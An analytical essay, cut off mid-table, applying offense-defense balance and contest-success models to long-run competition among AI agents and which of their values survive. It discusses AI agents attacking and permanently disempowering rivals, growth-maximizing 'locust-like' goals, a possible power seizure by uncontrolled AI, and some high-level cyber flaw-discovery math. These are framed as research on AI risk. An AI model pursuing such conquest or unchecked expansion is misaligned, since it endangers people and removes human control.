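# How the Balance Between Attack and Defence Affects Which Values Survive Among Competing AI Agents

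## What the question is and the terms it needs

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take or destroy what another holds, compared with how hard it is to protect it. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain wars and arms races between states. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence. If many AI agents, or coalitions of them, compete for resources over a long time, which of their goals will some agent still be pursuing at the end? An agent that uses part of its resources for art, the welfare of others, or anything else besides growth and fighting has less left to hold off a rival that puts everything into growth and fighting, but it may still survive if defence is easy enough.

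Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each control 100 units of resources (computing power, energy, machinery). A uses 20 units on something it values for its own sake and the other 80 on defence. B puts all 100 into expansion, which includes taking what A has. If one unit of attack cancels one unit of defence, B wins with 20 units left over. If it takes 1.5 units of attack to overcome each unit of defence, B needs 120 and has only 100. The break-even ratio is 1.25, since 80 × 1.25 = 100, so A should expect to survive if the ratio is any higher. This example is heavily simplified. A puts nothing into growth, so B could grow first and attack later with far more than 100 units. The example also assumes that the side with more effective force takes everything and that A has only one enemy.

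The cost ratio, k, is the number of units of resources that an attacker, here B, must spend to overcome one unit of defence. A higher k favours the defender. The value cost, c, is the share of its resources that an agent spends on what it values rather than on growth, attack or defence. It is one fifth for A and zero for B. The resource ratio, r, is the attackers' total resources divided by the defender's. It is 1 here and would be 3 if three agents like B attacked together. The cost ratio is the crudest of these quantities because it reduces weapons, terrain, secrecy and skill to a single number.

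### Jervis on attack and defence

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard definition of the balance in 1978. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defence has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces that already exist, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. The cost ratio k measures only the spending in the first question. Two agents whose defences take few resources but are slow to switch on could face a high k and still have a strong reason to strike first.

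Jervis's examples imply values of k from about one tenth to about 25. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that missiles costing $20,000 could destroy tanks costing half a million. If one missile had reliably stopped one tank, k would have been about 25. (Later studies of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgement.) Jervis also imagined guerrillas who could fight on foreign soil as well as at home, with ten defenders needed to destroy each one, which makes k about one tenth. Nuclear weapons are harder to fit into this scheme because no one can beat off a nuclear attack, but the threat of retaliation still protects a state. Jervis counted the result as equivalent to an advantage for defence. The United States was then spending less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. An agent whose values take resources to pursue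 is affected by how much it must devote to keeping what it has, and deterrence can reduce that amount as well as physical defences can.

When defence takes few resources, agents also have more left for everything else. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small stock of arms is enough to deter it. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again. The model supports the claim that a high k frees resources, but it covers the welfare of states, not how they use those resources or whether resource-intensive goals survive.

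Jervis added that a large defensive advantage makes aggression nearly impossible, provided the states are roughly equal in size. The analysis therefore needs r as well as k.

The second variable in Jervis's account is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. This matters because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The dilemma largely disappears if the measures that protect a state cannot also be used to attack. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, see preparations for an attack in good time, and ban specifically offensive weapons by treaty. Fortifications come close to this ideal, since a fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, but most weapons can also support an attack. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops.

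Preparations for attack and defence seem hard to tell apart in AI. Allan Dafoe (2022), a political scientist who works on AI governance, expects dangerous uses of AI to be harder to separate from beneficial ones than in the nuclear field. An agent that buys computing power to guard its own systems may look the same from outside as one preparing to break into someone else's. So even a high k may not leave agents with costly values in peace if their neighbours cannot see that the build-up is only for protection.

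### Agents, strategies and values

Competition can leave many agents in existence but only one set of goals. For example, an AI might make ten thousand copies of itself, some of which run mines, while others write software or guard borders. The copies would behave differently, but they would all have the same goals.

Competing agents can come to use the same strategies while still having different goals. For example, two agents with opposed goals may build identical power plants and weapons because those are the ones that win. Copying a rival's way of gaining power, while keeping one's own goals for using it, is called strategy-stealing.

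Value diversity means that agents with different final goals survive, each with enough resources to act on those goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent that must spend everything on defence to survive does not add to value diversity. A multipolar outcome, in which several independent agents hold decisive power, does not guarantee value diversity either, because those agents might all care only about growth. A unipolar outcome, in which one agent is in charge, could in principle protect many different ways of life.

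In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how a group with a competitive advantage eventually forces the others to adopt its ways or takes their resources. Adopting a better solar panel leaves an agent's values intact. But if a rival is ahead because it has stopped spending resources on something the agent values, copying the rival means giving that value up. An agent with fitness-maximizing values, which does whatever most increases its future numbers, resources or power, never faces this choice. Its value cost is zero by definition. The same is true of an agent with what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which values growth and consumption for their own sake.

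### How the worry developed

Nick Bostrom (2009) observed that people's reproductive instincts and child-rearing preferences do not currently maximize fitness, and that evolution needs many generations to reshape them. An AI agent that can copy and edit itself might not face that delay. Bostrom addressed the long-run danger earlier in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), an essay he began in 2001. In a mailing-list message that Michael Wilson (2004) quoted, Bostrom described its theme as how some "upward" evolutionary trajectories could lead to dystopian outcomes.

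The best-known version is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), in which the blogger Scott Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to stand for competition that nobody controls. In one of his examples, rats land on an island full of food and have the leisure to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more of them, and one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, although none wanted this result, and any sect that revives art dies out.

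Alexander named four restraints that keep the human world from already looking like the island: surplus resources, physical limits on exploitation, firms' and politicians' need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. Technology could erode all but the last. Easy defence is not on the list, although it could have saved the artistic rats. If they had been able to fence off a valley using few resources, the food-gatherers' higher numbers outside would not have mattered much, but the artists would still have had to stop the same sect from arising among themselves.

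In a race to build advanced AI, developers under pressure may cut corners on safety. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to any human value that trades off against competitive performance, because intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. Dafoe called this process value erosion. In the present world economy, the values being eroded may include privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Dafoe recounts that when Mark Zuckerberg prepared for questions in Congress about breaking up Facebook, one planned answer was that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

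The common objection is that centuries of military and economic competition have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies first that life did not obviously improve after the neolithic revolution, when farming replaced foraging. His second reply is that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more productive, so states needed educated, free and cooperative citizens. AI that replaces labour could remove that need. The second reply answers the objection only if AI replaces far more labour than it assists, but it shows that the gains of the past two centuries are weak evidence about a world where the competitors no longer depend on people.

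### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi turns the worry into an argument with explicit premises. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical example is farming. Early farmers were probably sicker and worse fed than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they won the fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Something similar could happen among digital minds, which might be easy to copy and modify and so might evolve quickly. It could also happen among settlers spreading through space, where those who use resources only to reproduce and claim more could gradually crowd out everyone else.

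Assadi finds three things that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves.
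- A strong defensive advantage could make both unnecessary, because an actor that no one can dislodge may ignore what its competitors do.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi illustrates defensive advantage with five states that have no practical way to attack one another and so can largely ignore each other's choices. The Andaman Islands are a rough precedent, since foragers there kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. That protection weakened when navigation improved, so Assadi asks for an advantage that is stable as well as strong, but does not say how strong.

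From here Assadi derives a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, its probability cannot be smaller than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The sign is "at least" because the safeguards might exist and still fail. A world government could permit the very practices it has the power to ban, or could fall apart after a million years. The probabilities are conditional because the safeguards affect one another. Strong defence, for instance, makes world conquest harder and so closes one road to world government. Assadi supplies no numbers, but a made-up case shows the force of the formula. Someone who wants to put the chance of an evolutionary future below 1 percent must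 believe that the whole product is below 1 percent. With equal factors, that means being at least 78 percent sure of each safeguard in turn, even on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed. (The bound also sets aside extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI; anyone who thinks these likely should scale it down.)

The argument depends mostly on the premise of inevitability. Assadi accepts it, and told Hear This Idea that without any of the three there seems to be no way out. Yet Assadi's paper describes a world with no global government and many uncompetitive practices, such as rules that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi attributes this to wealth far above subsistence and to technology that changes too fast for selection to settle on the winning practices. Both conditions may be temporary, but if they lasted, uncompetitive values could survive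 without any of the three safeguards. The bound therefore holds only for someone who expects growth and invention to slow eventually.

Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. The definition refers only to what people would have chosen, and today's world contains many good things even though competition did much to shape it. Assadi makes the narrower claim that winning and being good are different properties, and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. If the best possible future is also many times better than a merely good one, even a fairly pleasant evolutionary future could fall drastically short of it.

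## How much defence a costly value requires

Assadi's third safeguard is a defensive advantage so strong that an actor can ignore its competitors. Two inequalities roughly show how strong it must be. They are simple illustrations built from k, c and r, not published results, and they leave out growth. The defender and the rival each have a fixed stock of resources, and the rival decides whether to attack.

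### Attackers who will spend everything

Count the defender's total resources as 1. It spends c on its values and the rest, 1 − c, on defence. Each unit of defence takes k units of attack to overcome, so the attacker needs k(1 − c) units in all. If the attacker has r units and will use every one of them, the defender holds out when

k(1 − c) ≥ r, which is the same as c ≤ 1 − r/k

A tie counts as a successful defence. With equal resources and k = 3, an agent can devote up to two thirds of its resources to its values and still defend itself, but with k = 1 it can devote none. The table shows the most an agent can devote to its values in some other cases.

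| Cost ratio | Equal attacker (r = 1) | Three times larger (r = 3) | Nine times larger (r = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0% | defender loses | defender loses |
| k = 3 | 67% | 0% | defender loses |
| k = 10 | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| k = 25 | 96% | 88% | 64% |

Suppose nine agents combine against a tenth of the same size, whose value cost is 0.2. The tenth agent needs 0.8k ≥ 9, so k must be at least 11.25. Most of that requirement comes from being outnumbered, because the agent would need a k of 9 even if it gave up its values altogether. The resource ratio can also change, since defenders may pool their forces and rivals with no costly values may grow faster.

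It is hard to say which row of the table is realistic. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, argue that a cost ratio of this kind can be measured. The military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength often fails. Bressler and colleagues recount that in the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915, the French had three times the men and guns at the point of attack but did not break through. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) casts doubt on whether a single balance is worth defining, because the term can refer to spending, damage, coercion or difficulty.

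The inequality also assumes that an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail. Economists more often use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or, as Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*, its share of the prize. In the version that Bressler and colleagues use, rewritten with k, an attacker that puts in effort A against a defence of D wins with probability A/(A + kD). An agent with k = 3 and c = 0.2 looks safe from an attacker with equal resources under the inequality, because k(1 − c) is 2.4, well above 1. Under this formula, the attacker wins 29 percent of the time, and the agent has about a 3 percent chance of surviving ten such attacks. The thresholds are therefore best read as the minimum defence an agent needs.

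### Attackers who want a profit

Few attackers would spend everything they own to destroy one neighbour. Suppose instead that the attacker wants to end up richer. Let d be the share of its resources that the defender spends on defence, and q the share of the defender's resources that an attacker could capture. Breaking in costs kd and brings in q, so the attack loses resources when

kd > q

With k = 3 and q = 0.6, the break-even point is a fifth of the agent's resources, whatever the attacker's size. An agent that puts slightly more than that into defence can use almost four fifths of its resources for other things. Nine equal rivals acting together would leave this agent alone if they only wanted its resources. If they wanted to eliminate it regardless of the resources they used, they would succeed even if it put everything into defence.

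The attacker's motives therefore matter as much as its strength. An agent with fitness-maximizing values, the main kind of competitor at issue, has no reason to spend 0.7 units to capture 0.6 unless winning brings some further gain, such as removing a future threat. An attacker that hates the defender's goals, or wants to stop it from acting on them, is more dangerous here than one that only wants its resources.

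Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) presents an economic model that distinguishes offensive weapons, used to take property, from fortifications, which protect it. The paper focuses on a possible "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody makes offensive weapons and property is fully secure, though the fortifications still require resources. Their *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) follows a family of producers over generations. The early generations tolerate raids. As their property becomes less secure, a later generation finds it better to build enough fortifications to deter the raiders, and its productive capital then grows more slowly than before. Deterrence can preserve an agent's values but still leave it poorer than its rivals.

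A recent model of AI security has a similar threshold. In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the defender first pays for two abilities, finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this and chooses how hard to search. It gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (gain per day from a working break-in × flaws found per unit of search) ÷ cost per unit of search

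The condition for deterrence does not depend on the attacker's total wealth. If its right-hand side is 1, with rates per day, a defender can deter attacks by taking an average of one day to find a flaw and one day to repair a break-in. It could also take ten days to find a flaw if it repairs a break-in within 2.4 hours. When deterrence costs more than the losses it prevents, the defender does better to accept some attacks. An agent with costly values could do this if each attack takes only a little, but not if one successful attack would destroy it.

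The defender can partly control q. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models a war in which a stronger attack destroys more of the territory's value. This makes defending easier even if a unit of attack takes no more resources than a unit of defence. An AI agent that could reliably wipe its machines before losing them would be similarly protected.

Patience has the opposite effect. In the model of Bressler and colleagues, victory removes the rival for good, so the winner never has to arm again. A state that values the distant future as much as the present therefore puts all its resources into arms if it goes to war, unless the war would be so destructive that even certain victory is not worth having. A large enough defensive advantage still keeps the peace. Human leaders discount the future, but an AI agent might not, and a patient profit-seeker could behave much like an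 attacker who will spend everything. However, the states in the model have fixed incomes, so they can expand only by conquest. While there are unclaimed resources, an attacker could invest its war budget in growth instead. The second threshold is therefore probably less reliable once everything has an owner.

### Many places to defend

So far the attacker has had to overcome all of the defence at once. Suppose instead that an agent spreads its defence evenly over ten sites, the attacker can choose which one to attack, and losing any site is fatal. An agent with c = 0.2 then has 0.08 units at each site. To withstand an equal rival, it needs 0.08k ≥ 1, so k must be at least 12.5, compared with 1.25 for a single site. In general, with n sites, k must be at least nr/(1 − c).

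Against an attacker who wants a profit, however, an agent split across ten sites is as safe as it would be at one, provided each site holds a tenth of the defence and a tenth of what is worth taking. Both sides of the second inequality then shrink by the same factor. The agent becomes vulnerable if one site holds far more than its share of what is worth taking, or gives access to the other sites.

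Some defences also protect every site at once. An agent can copy a software repair to all ten sites using almost no extra resources, which would bring the required k back towards 1.25. Until the repair arrives, however, one flaw may expose all ten to attack.

Attackers can make many attempts as well as choose their target. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences before they are detected. A small change in the speed of detection relative to the attack has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders who lose speed can compensate by adding defences in proportion. They can also slow attacks down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave.

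### How the balance changes with scale

If k is constant and three million dollars of attack just overcomes one million of defence, then six million just overcomes two. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is only a special case. They give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border but did not extend along the border with Belgium. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for this gap, which Germany exploited in 1940. If both sides had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, so doubling both sides' resources could have favoured the defender.

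Their model of a ground invasion has ten points where an attacker might strike. The defender does not know which it will be and spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates, but only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. Call that maximum one unit, and suppose that each unit of defence destroys two units of attack. With one unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one of them, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. Their formula gives these results as both forces grow equally:

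| Units on each side | Units that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

When both sides gain resources, the attacker benefits at first because it has more troops to push through the defender's weak points. Later the defender benefits because it has no weak points left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In the last row, once the defender has five units, even an attacker with fifty gets nobody through, because the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any point. Defence then takes a fixed amount of resources instead of a fixed share. An agent with 6.25 units and a value cost of 0.2 has exactly the five it needs, while an agent with 50 units needs only a tenth of its resources for defence. If this holds more widely, wealth makes costly values easier to keep. But a richer agent may also have a longer border,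 and the model covers only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that several rounds would usually give the same pattern, though they had not studied this in depth.

The Normandy landings of 1944 show the gaps and the crowding. The Allies ran a long deception campaign that made the German army guard many possible landing places, so the Allies outnumbered the defenders where they landed. They still suffered several times the German casualties, and Sword Beach became congested. With far larger forces on both sides, Germany could have guarded every likely beach more easily, while the Allies would have had little room for more troops.

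Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. The defender must win at any point it covers fully. It must be able to cover every point fully if it spends enough. If it spends less, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but success at a single point must gain the attacker something of value.

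Missile defence probably fails the condition of full coverage. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and every missile that gets through hits. With one interceptor per missile, the defender can expect one hit from ten missiles and a hundred from a thousand. To expect only one hit from a thousand missiles, the defender needs three interceptors for each, or three thousand in total. Measured in missiles, k has fallen from 1 to one third just because the attack is larger. A dense enough wall of interceptors would solve the problem, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn might fill the air around a target more successfully. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

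### A hundred software flaws

Software is the more relevant case for AI agents, since much of what they own can be reached through a network. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the developers and users do not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four of them in the Windows operating system. In the model of Garfinkel and Dafoe, the attacker and the defender both search the defender's software, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that no new flaws appear, and that finds rise in proportion to effort until none are left. The number of flaws that only the attacker has found is then

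flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender misses

Take a system with 100 flaws and let both sides find the same share of them.

| Share found by each side | Found by the attacker | Also found by the defender | Found only by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | about 1 |

At 10 percent, the defender's ten discoveries eliminate only one of the attacker's ten. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued on similar grounds that searching for flaws does little to help defenders. The table suggests that he is right when effort is low and wrong when it is high. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the result to rival AI agents. If each side finds one flaw, they are unlikely to find the same one, and the defender becomes safe only when it can find and repair most or all of the flaws.

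As in the invasion, the attacker's size matters less as the defender finds more flaws. When the defender has found 90, an attacker with equal resources has 9 that still work, and an attacker with unlimited resources has 10.

Averages understate the danger if a single flaw is enough to destroy an agent. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side has a 99 percent chance of finding any given one. On average, the attacker finds about one flaw that the defender missed, but the chance that it finds at least one is still 63 percent. To reduce that chance below 1 percent, the defender would have to find roughly 99.99 percent of the flaws. An agent that keeps its systems separate, so that it loses only part of what it has in any one break-in, can survive while finding a much smaller share.

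If both sides use similar tools, their searches will not be independent. They will tend to discover the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that greater overlap favours defence. This overlap could matter a great deal among AI agents built from the same underlying model.

New flaws, by contrast, give the attacker more openings. Suppose each side has found 99 percent of the existing flaws, and the defender then installs an update with 20 new ones. When each side has found half of the new flaws, the attacker knows of five that the defender has missed, plus the one left from before. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) limits the point about finite flaws to "any fixed system", which excludes an agent that is growing or improving itself. The paper also notes that organisations benefit from large suppliers' security spending, but often run enough software of their own to need separate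 investment.

Majumdar and Chavan make the difference between fixed and growing systems precise. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, the defender has at least a 10 percent chance of finding each open one in every round, and its repairs work and last. After 93 rounds, it has at least a 99 percent chance of having closed them all. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks are much faster. If each round turns up one of the 100 attacks at random, closing them one by one takes about 519 rounds on average, but if they fall into ten equal families and one repair closes a family, it takes about 29. When new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, the defender still closes each of them eventually, but there may never be a moment when all are closed, and a patient attacker needs only one opening.

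The table also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but repair takes time. If a defender has found 99 flaws and repaired 60, an attacker that has also found 99 can still exploit about 40. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "patch lag" in power grids and other critical infrastructure, where software can stay unrepaired for years or decades because the system cannot stop running or the developer has gone out of business.

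Faster discovery can make this worse. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue. If usable discoveries arrive faster than the organisation can handle them, the backlog grows, and staff start to overlook dangerous flaws among minor ones. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity brought the final index of compromised systems to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent brought it only to 0.83, and doing both brought it to 0.62. These numbers depend on parameters Faghani chose rather than measured, but they suggest that an agent should expand repair along with discovery.

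*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) derives a stricter condition for when attackers keep multiplying. The expected number of break-ins stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the repair of flaws. A large lead over attackers in one does not make up for falling behind in the other, because the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract enormous numbers of attacks. Only measured cyber data can show which of these rates is highest in practice.

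The balance between attack and defence can also be measured in time instead of cost. In the model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the leading AI agent permanently disempowers the next one if its attack time is shorter than the other's defence time plus the lag between them. If an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes six, and the second agent starts five days late, the defence is ready on day eleven, one day after the attack, even though it takes less time to prepare.

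## How a small advantage becomes total control

In that example, a one-day lead lets the first agent permanently disempower the second. In many other contests, a slight lead only wins an agent slightly more resources. If it can use those resources in its next attack, a lead of a few percent may grow until one agent holds everything. Whether this happens depends largely on decisiveness, m, which is how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in the resources each side ends up with.

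### Two formulas for dividing a prize

The usual contest success function goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the ratio form. If two sides put in efforts C1 and C2, then

side 1's share ÷ side 2's share = (C1/C2)^m

As before, a share can also mean a chance of winning everything. Suppose one side fights with 60 units and the other with 40.

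| Decisiveness (m) | Share of the side with 60 units |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win everything. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations of military combat, a standard model of battle, make this assumption. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra unit at first brings a larger gain than the one before. If m = 3 and the opponent has 100 units, this continues until a side has about 79 units and a third of the prize. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m below 1 "poor-rewarding" and those with m above 1 "rich-rewarding".

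The ratio form has an awkward consequence. A side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort at all, however small. Peace is therefore never stable, because if neither side is armed, either one can take the whole prize with a single soldier. Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, depends on how many more units one side has:

side 1's share = 1 / (1 + e^(s(C2 − C1)))

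Here s sets how steeply the share changes. With s = 0.04, a side that makes no effort against an opponent's 100 units still keeps about 2 percent, which is plausible because a victor has to find and extract the spoils. Peace can also last if the prize is worth 100 to each side, because neither gains by arming first, and each keeps half. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first puts in about 66 units of effort, and the second makes no effort and keeps 6.7 percent.

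Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit wars on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires. Refuges may protect an agent that puts resources into its values, but this protection may weaken as all agents grow richer. Suppose two agents have 100 units each. The first puts 20 into its values and 80 into fighting, and the second puts all 100 into fighting. Under the difference form with s = 0.04, the first gets 31 percent. If both become ten times richer and s stays the same, the gap in fighting resources widens from 20 units to 200, and the first agent's share falls to 0.03 percent. Under the ratio form with m = 1, it would get 44 percent in both cases. Refuges would have to grow along with the armies to prevent this fall.

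### Producing or fighting

These formulas take the size of the prize as given. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) considers contestants who fight over the resources they live on. Anarchy here means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. A later printing (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives the examples of gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Such a system can be orderly and last a long time. It can also collapse into a hierarchy, or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, where nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

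Each contestant divides its resources between production and fighting. In *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, Hausken (2005) writes this division as R = aE + bF, where R is the contestant's resources, E is its productive effort, F is its fighting effort, and a and b are the resources needed for each unit of E and F. Production brings income from what the contestant already holds, and fighting determines how much it will hold.

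Hirshleifer's conclusion is that anarchy lasts only if two conditions are met. Returns to fighting must diminish strongly, which means that m must be low enough, and incomes must exceed a viability minimum, the least that a contestant needs to survive. A simplified version of the model shows why. Let one unit of resources buy one unit of either kind of effort, and let the two sides devote fractions f1 and f2 of their resources to fighting. Their holdings stop changing when R1/R2 = (f1R1/f2R2)^m, which gives

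R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1 − m))

The exponent is 1 when m is 0.5 and 9 when m is 0.9, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1. A side that fights slightly less hard than its rival therefore ends up with slightly fewer resources when m is low, and almost none when m is close to 1. Once m exceeds 1, the balance becomes unstable, because the side with more resources can fight harder and so gain still more.

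Income can fall too low for survival before m reaches 1. If two identical contestants each choose the fraction that brings the highest lasting income, taking the other's fraction as given, both devote m/(2 − m) of their resources to fighting. That is a third at m = 0.5, half at m = 2/3 and 82 percent at m = 0.9. Suppose the contestants have a total of 100 units of resources and each must put at least 15 into production to survive. Two identical contestants can then both survive only if m is at most about 0.82. Adding contestants also reduces how much each puts into production. At m = 0.5, three contestants would put in 20 units each, but four would put in only 14.3 each, which is below the minimum. A high viability minimum therefore limits how many independent agents can last, even when fighting is not very decisive.

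The result depends on whether the winner gains the means to fight again. In Hausken's 2005 model, agents fight over the goods they have produced, but each keeps its own resources whether it wins or loses. Greater decisiveness then leads to more fighting and lower incomes, but no sudden collapse. With two identical agents and m = 2, each still puts a third of its resources into production. Competing AI agents seem closer to Hirshleifer's case if they fight over computing power and energy, since the winner can use both for further attacks.

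The outcome also depends on how the contestants are organised internally. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, describes Hirshleifer's anarchy as breaking down abruptly when decisiveness (m) is above 1 or incomes are too low. If the contestants are groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to others, Hausken finds that production and fighting can coexist even with m above 1. High decisiveness still makes the balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can last. Copies of a single AI with one shared goal would have little reason to leave the fighting to one another, so Hirshleifer's model, which treats each contestant as undivided, probably fits them better.

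Dowd (1997) objected in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* that Hirshleifer's model covers only anarchies in which violence settles disputes. Agents without a ruler may also settle disputes peacefully, in which case a high m need not lead to collapse.

### An illustration with repeated rounds

The same mechanism can be applied to one agent with costly values and one without. The following is an illustration, not a published result. Let x be the value-keeper's resources divided by its rival's. In each round, the value-keeper spends a share c of its resources on its values and the rest on fighting, while the rival spends everything on fighting. The ratio form then divides all the resources again, so that

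next x = (x(1 − c))^m

When m is below 1, x settles at (1 − c)^(m/(1 − m)), wherever it starts. The table gives the value-keeper's final share of all resources.

| Decisiveness | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| m = 0.75 | 46% | 34% | 11% |
| m = 0.9 | 39% | 12% | 0.2% |
| m = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The value-keeper can choose c, the fraction of its resources it spends on its values, to maximize the amount it spends on them in each round. At m = 0.5, the best c is about 0.59, which lets it spend 17 percent of the world's resources on its values every round. At m = 0.9, the best c is about 0.13, and it can spend only 3 percent. Greater decisiveness thus reduces both the resources an agent can keep and the fraction of them it can spend on its values.

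When m is above 1, the outcome depends on the starting point. With m = 2 and c = 0.2, the value-keeper takes everything if it starts with more than 1.56 times its rival's resources, and loses everything if it starts with less. After eight rounds, a value-keeper that started with 1.5 times its rival's resources has less than 0.01 percent of the total, while one that started with 1.6 times as much has more than 99.8 percent.

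The head start the value-keeper needs shrinks as m rises further. At m = 1.1, it would need more than 11 times its rival's resources, because its lead grows only slowly when m is barely above 1, while it uses up some resources on its values in every round. As m grows without limit, the requirement falls towards 1.25 times. Very decisive conflict can therefore favour values that use up resources, if the agent that holds them is already well ahead. However, only one agent's values end up in control, so value diversity disappears whichever agent wins, unless the winner chooses to preserve other ways of life.

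Papazyan (2026) studies a richer model, in which competing lineages build up power, and power raises their chances of winning conflicts over resources. The society can approach equality, oligarchy or dictatorship. In large societies with unchecked competition, power and resources generally end up with a few lineages. Several sets of values could survive in an oligarchy, though far fewer than at the start.

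A rival might also fight less hard than the illustration assumes. In the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, two nations with equal fighting skill compete for a prize that neither owns yet, with m = 1. Each does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value on the fight. Both gain the same amount, even if one is a hundred times richer, because the richer nation has no reason to spend more, a result called the "paradox of power".

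The poorer nation loses that protection when the prize is large compared with what it has. If its resources are worth only 4 percent of the prize, it spends them all and wins a fifth of the prize, while the richer nation wins the rest. If the prize is worth more than four times what the richer nation owns, both spend everything and their gains are proportional to their wealth. Agents competing for resources much larger than their current holdings would be in this last position, where a small agent gets no help because its rival holds nothing back.

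### How decisiveness differs from the cost ratio

The cost ratio k determines which side has the advantage once the defender's benefit from defending is counted, and decisiveness sets how much that advantage affects the chance of winning. In the earlier example, the defender has 0.8 units of defence against the attacker's 1, so the defender is ahead if k = 3 and behind if k = 1. Under the ratio form, the attacker's chance of winning is as follows.

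| Decisiveness | k = 1 | k = 3 |
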